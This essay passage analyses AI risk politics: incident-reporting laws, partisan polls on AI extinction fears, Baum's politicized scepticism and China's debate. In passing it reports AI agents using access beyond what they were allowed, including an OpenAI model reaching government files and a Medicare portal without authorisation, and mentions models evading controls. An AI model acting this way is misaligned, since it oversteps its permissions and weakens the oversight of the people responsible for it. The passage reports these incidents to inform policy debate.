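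The American government had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so companies could again share models early without displeasing Washington. The episode lasted only weeks, but it showed that a foreign government can interrupt the British public's main independent source of evidence on unreleased models. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill also has a reason to soften a harsh report, because the developer could refuse access next time. Compulsory access would remove that reason, though the British institute could not easily enforce it against a company in California.

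### Reports to officials and reports to the public

Disclosure laws compel developers to share information about risk, but much of it goes to officials rather than the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of the risks they assessed. Developers may remove trade secrets and dangerous details if they describe what kind of information they left out and why. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The public can't request those reports and will see only annual summaries, beginning in 2027, that don't identify the companies.

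The EU's AI Act makes a similar division. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate the models' risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which generally has to respect confidentiality. An official who receives several reports of models evading their controls can see a pattern that no single company sees, but outside researchers cannot check whether the official has interpreted it correctly.

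The American government is considering a reporting duty of its own. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to send him recommendations. Under its charter, the force will consider whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Wiblin thinks there may be enough support in Congress for having companies report incidents to Congress instead. Congress could then hold public hearings about the incidents, whereas an intelligence director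 would usually keep the information secret.

An incident at the State Department shows why it matters who receives incident reports. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* attributes the details to the *New York Times* and quotes Clayton using the case to argue for mandatory reporting. If Anthropic had been required to notify only the government, the public might still have had to wait for a newspaper to report the incident.

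Legislatures and inquiries can make AI incidents public while people still remember what happened. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. In October an Australian inquiry took up an OpenAI agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. After such an incident, the company wants to appear careful and the government agency wants its website to appear secure, so each has a motive to blame the other. An inquiry can compare the company's record of what its agent did with the agency's record of what happened on its computers. If it publishes both, independent engineers can check whether the agent bypassed security controls or used access that had been left unprotected.

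## How government and party positions change the argument

A government can change the debate about AI just by taking a public position. Once presidents and parties take positions on a danger, many voters judge it by who is warning about it. Critch and Krueger warned about this politicization.

### How a factual question becomes a party question

The process starts when leaders take different sides. Most voters don't have time to study AI alignment or climate change, so they follow politicians they already trust. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge a generous welfare policy and a harsh one. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the harsh one. When he told students which policy their own party supported, they tended to support it too, whether it was generous or harsh, and believed they had judged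 it on its merits.

The belief then becomes a sign of loyalty. Someone who disagrees with their party about global warming may annoy their friends, while being wrong has almost no effect on them, because one voter's opinion does not change the climate. People also begin to judge evidence by who offers it. In 2011 Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans the credentials of an invented climate scientist and varied what he had supposedly written. Participants were much more likely to accept him as an expert when his view was common among people like themselves.

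Climate change is the usual example of this process. In the late 1990s, about half of each American party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about two-fifths of Republicans said so. The split was not inevitable, since the Republican George H. W. Bush had promised during his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect.

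Critch and Krueger cite two studies of this division. McCright and Dunlap examined ten years of Gallup polls and found that Democrats with more education worried more about the climate, while Republicans with more education worried about as much as other Republicans, or less. So a lack of information can't explain the gap. Hart and Nisbet gave 240 people in New York State a news story about climate change harming farmers' health. Support for climate policy rose among Democrats but fell among Republicans who read about victims living far away. Later researchers have often failed to find such a backlash, so this small experiment is weaker evidence than the polls.

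### Baum's argument about doubt

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, asked whether someone could use doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the question better, from politicized scepticism, which has some other aim, such as preventing a regulation. His main example was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s answered evidence about cancer by insisting that the science was unsettled. Such a campaign can succeed just by prolonging the argument, because governments are slow to regulate while experts seem to disagree.

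Baum gave four reasons why the tactic might work even better for superintelligence:

- Many of the people who know most about the danger would be building the technology. It would be as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had studied whether it causes cancer.
- Doubt is already common among computer scientists, partly because exaggerated promises led to cuts in AI funding in the 1970s and 1980s. A company would have plenty of sincere sceptics to quote.
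- Climate forecasts rest partly on simple physics that anyone can test in a laboratory. Forecasts about superintelligence rest on ideas about intelligence, so experts are less likely to agree.
- Some of the companies that might build superintelligence also run the search engines and social networks where people would follow the argument.

Baum found only hints of politicized scepticism at the time, and later events fit his prediction only partly. The AI industry's spending on elections shows that the motive he described is real. But the heads of three frontier labs signed a statement in 2023 ranking the danger of AI alongside nuclear war, which no tobacco company's chief executive did for cigarettes. Baum had allowed for this, noting that companies might express concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. With that addition,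 his theory can explain both a company that denies the danger and one that warns of it, so an observer can infer little about motive from either kind of statement.

This definition of "politicized" scepticism depends on what the speaker wants, but a sceptic who owns shares in an AI company may still be right. The label also gives other people an excuse not to answer the objection. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts sceptics' objections by content, which is a better starting point because readers can examine an objection without knowing who pays the person making it. One objection is that a superintelligence can never be built, and another is that a system so capable would understand what people really want.

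Warnings can be political tools too. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", drawing governments' energy towards speculative future systems. Baum took no side on whether superintelligence is dangerous, and his distinction applies equally to warnings meant to win a budget and doubts meant to prevent a law.

Critch and Krueger cite Baum in their own warning about politicization, which covers arguments on both sides. They add that political pressure can affect which problems scientists choose to study. If alignment became associated with one political party, researchers who wanted to stay out of politics might choose another field. This would be hard to detect because the work they chose not to do would leave no published record.

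### The case for letting the parties fight

Some people who fear extinction would welcome a party that took up their cause, but legislators have limited time and mostly act on what voters demand, and voters are not demanding much on AI. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only about 2 per cent both thought it likely and named AI, few enough for a politician to ignore safely.

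On this view, if neither party takes the danger seriously, there is almost no chance of a strong law. If one party does and wins half the elections, the country has a fair chance of passing one half the time. Any conflict that follows has to be accepted in order to get a decision.

This reasoning assumes that the other party would keep ignoring the subject, but that party might start to oppose it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some people who work on AI policy think Biden's support made Republicans hostile to ideas they had barely considered. Others think Republicans opposed the order only weakly, as they opposed most of what Biden did, and could still be persuaded. Similarly, in American climate policy, Democrats passed a huge climate law in 2022 without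 any Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans ended many of its tax credits early.

How much partisanship matters depends on the policy. A president acting alone can order government tests, and a state controlled by one party can pass a disclosure law, as California did. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting. Campaigners who want an international agreement to halt superintelligence therefore need support from both parties, and the agreement would have to survive many changes of government. Making the issue one party's cause could be disastrous for them, even if it brought some early victories.

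Parties can also disagree about policy while agreeing about the facts. Two politicians may both see a 10 per cent chance of extinction but differ over whether to slow AI development if China does not. Voters need that sort of disagreement to choose between them. Politicization becomes harmful when people's estimates of the danger depend on their party.

### What polls by party show

In 2023 Republicans were, if anything, slightly more worried about AI than Democrats. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey from that May, and the radio station WIOD reported a YouGov poll in August with an even smaller gap.

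YouGov has also asked how concerned people are "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. In September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about the pace of AI development. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives their results by party. YouGov (2026) had asked nearly the same question a few months earlier.

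| Poll | Answer counted | Republican or conservative | Democratic or liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI threatens humanity | 70% | 60% |
| YouGov, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 78% | 75% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% | 42% |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 44% | 61% |
| Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 61% | 72% |
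| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing "too fast" | 54% | 76% |
| Public First, September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 44% | 58% |

The polls define the two sides differently. Reuters/Ipsos and Public First divided people by their vote in the previous presidential election, while YouGov's comparison of 2023 with 2026 divides them by ideology. The wording also matters. A person can be "concerned" because extinction seems likely, or because it would be terrible however unlikely it is. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 43 per cent were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, but 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending it. Since "any cause" includes AI, these answers can't simply reflect how likely people think extinction is. They suggest that naming a cause prompts some people to worry.

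Wording is a poor explanation for the change in YouGov's own results, however. Liberals' concern rose by 19 points in three years, while conservatives' hardly changed. If Americans had all reacted the same way to more capable models and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, conservatives' concern should have risen too. Liberals may distrust an industry they associate with Trump, or the two groups may have heard different news. The poll can't show which, or whether liberals are now too worried or conservatives not worried enough.

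Part of the gap may arise because supporters of the party out of power are gloomier in general, not just about AI. When YouGov asked about the danger that some technology, not necessarily AI, will end the human race, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned. This explanation would also fit the Reuters/Ipsos result from 2023, when Biden was president and Trump's voters worried more. But conservatives' concern in the YouGov polls did not fall when Trump returned to office, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

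The Blaze presents the Public First poll as a sign of agreement because 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also describes little difference between the parties. Both overlook the next answer, a "significant" risk, which 26 per cent of the Democratic candidate's voters chose, compared with 17 per cent of Trump's. Voters were more divided over policy. Trump's voters favoured a pause by 44 per cent to 40, and the Democratic candidate's voters by 58 to 28.

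The gap between the parties over the pace of AI grew from 5 points in YouGov's poll to 22 in the AP-NORC poll four months later. In between, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, proposed to ban the development of superintelligence. The gap would be expected to grow if voters were following their leaders, but the two organisations recruit people differently, so some of the apparent growth may come from the methods. Researchers could test the leaders' influence directly by showing a random half of a sample a warning attributed to a politician and the other half the same warning with no name attached.

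Similar levels of concern in the two parties can also be misleading. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Two years earlier the figures were 59 and 46 per cent. Concern had fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats, so the levels may have matched only because the two trends were crossing. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) calls AI "relatively nonpartisan" because 84 to 87 per cent of Republicans, Democrats and independents consider it risky for society. Those figures include everyone who thinks AI is at least "somewhat" risky, so they could hide large differences in how worried people are.

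### Regulation and data centres

Opinion on regulation depends partly on who would do the regulating. In 2023, with Biden in office, 59 per cent of Republicans told Fox News that they had little confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. By March 2025 Trump was president, and 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Democrats trusted the European Union more than their own country to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats were still more doubtful than Republicans in February 2026. A question about "government regulation" therefore measures opinions of the president as well as of AI.

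The parties differ somewhat on regulation itself, and did before Trump returned. In a Pew survey reported by Governing (2023), 39 per cent of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats worried that the government would go too far in regulating AI. Republicans are also more likely to see competition with China as important, while Democrats give more weight to the environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control.

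Data centres have not divided the parties in the same way. Talking Points Memo sees little difference between Republicans and Democrats on them, though it gives no figures. It also treats opposition to data centres as separate from fear of extinction. A farmer who objects to a new power line and a software engineer who fears superintelligence could support the same local ban for unrelated reasons.

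Neither party has yet made AI its own issue. In an early 2026 poll, 20 per cent of voters thought Republicans would handle it better, 19 per cent chose Democrats, and a third said neither party was adequate (The Washington Times, 2026). The AP-NORC results in September were similar. Views of AI companies may be dividing faster. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties viewed these companies similarly in 2024, but that two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. However, 35 per cent of Democrats in the same survey said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, so people may distinguish the technology from the companies selling it.

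The polls suggest that politicization has begun but is much less advanced than it was for climate change. The 17-point gap on YouGov's extinction question is about half the 2008 gap on global warming, and many conservatives are still worried about AI.

### What American officials have said

Officials began to take clearer positions after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports his view that the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the dangers. These could all help, but none is evidence that developers know how to align a superintelligence, which Coxon and his colleagues doubted. Michael was also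 not a neutral judge, because his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from the company.

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded to the same warning by demanding that Anthropic's share sale stop until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Investors do have an interest in knowing whether the claims are true. But the administration was in conflict with Anthropic when one official dismissed the warning and Sacks used it against the company. An outsider might reasonably wonder whether either man would have said the same about a firm on better terms with the White House.

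Trump rejected the policies usually proposed in response to warnings of existential risk from AI more clearly than he rejected the danger itself. By 14 September, according to Axios, he had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He argued that slowing down would help China. Yet on 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that calls for internal and external reviews. Five days later he named the head of a "Super Intelligence Force" to recommend what the government should do.

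A government that thought superintelligence was a fantasy would not act this way. But an administration can adopt the vocabulary of people who warn about AI while refusing their main request, as this one has. The accord is not legally binding, and it would help the public debate only if the companies published what their reviewers found. The Force could be more useful, because its members will have to write down a position that other people can criticise. The president's judgement is a poor substitute for rules, because even people who trust him completely can't know who will hold the office when the most dangerous systems arrive.

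Members of Congress are less divided about the danger than about what to do. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. The two agree on very little, and Cruz has campaigned against state regulation of AI, so Republicans who would ignore Sanders may listen to Cruz. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, pointed to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has supporters in both parties and would create oversight of advanced models.

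A fear shared by both parties can keep open the factual question of whether AI could cause human extinction, even if politicians fight over the remedy. That depends on Cruz and others continuing to voice the fear. If Trump's supporters came to treat talk of extinction as a Democratic attack on American industry, Republicans who repeated it would start to suffer politically.

### Racing and regulating

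A government that treats AI as a national race has a reason to doubt warnings, because acting on them might let a rival win. It can also portray people who give warnings as helping the rival. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A regulator, however, has a reason to accept weak warnings too easily, because its staff and budget grow if people believe the danger is serious.

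Hardly any government regulates AI without also competing in it, which makes the two roles difficult to compare. The European Union comes closest to only regulating, but at the Paris summit it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same month, while its ministers were promoting AI as a source of growth. In each case, official language moved away from extinction as interest in competing grew. Other things changed too, including who governed Britain and the United States, so the link is only suggestive.

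The idea of a race also affects voters. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. A Politico poll in September 2026 was much more evenly split. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) explains that the poll asked whether slowing down was acceptable if America might then fall behind, and many people, especially Trump voters, prioritized keeping the lead.

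The Fox question lets people choose caution without accepting any particular loss, while the Politico question names a loss they would have to accept. Neither is unfair, but a campaigner could use the first to show that almost everyone wants caution, and an industry lobbyist could use the second to show that the country is split. Both would leave out the possibility that the United States and China slow down together.

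### Public debate in China

China's government has publicly raised the possibility of catastrophe from AI, even though it directs much of the AI industry and supervises the media. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework that includes the danger of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from people. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems of early warning and emergency response.

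Prominent scientists discuss extinction openly. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, joined Hinton and Bengio at a meeting in Beijing that called for "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

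Other people in China think the greater danger is falling behind. Yin Hejun, the science minister, argued in 2024 that development was the best guarantee of security. The Party's standard line is that officials should balance development and security, which leaves experts room to argue about the balance in articles, at conferences and in advice to ministries. Company employees rarely take part in this public argument. One exception was Chen Deli, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, who said at a conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, though he was talking mainly about jobs.

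China limits who may organise and whom they may blame. A Chinese scientist can say that a future AI might escape human control, but could not safely say that the Communist Party is unfit to control it. Campaigners cannot form an independent movement and protest at a laboratory, as PauseAI members do elsewhere. The government blocks X, and its 2023 rules for generative AI require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". China has had no well-known equivalent of the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, which roughly 1,400 frontier lab employees signed.

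In China, general warnings are probably much safer to give than specific ones. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for telling colleagues about a dangerous new illness, which turned out to be covid-19. China had plans for epidemics, and its scientists could discuss epidemics freely in the abstract. Li got into trouble because he warned about a particular outbreak that local officials did not want to admit. An engineer who reported that a Chinese model had evaded its controls might face the same problem, whatever the national framework said about such risks.

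A one-party state avoids the kind of politicization that has begun in America, since no rival party can make fear of AI its cause. But its leaders could end the discussion quickly if they decided it was harming the industry. Surveys are also harder to interpret there. In an international Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country's population, and people who hear mostly approved news may be more optimistic than they would be if they heard open debate.

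This affects the American debate too, because the most common objection to slowing down is that China never would. Whether that is true depends on what a few Chinese leaders believe and what they would accept in return. Their published statements show that they know the arguments about losing control, but not how much weight they give those arguments. American officials can therefore describe China as certain to race, and campaigners can describe it as ready to cooperate, while voters in either party have little evidence to check these claims.
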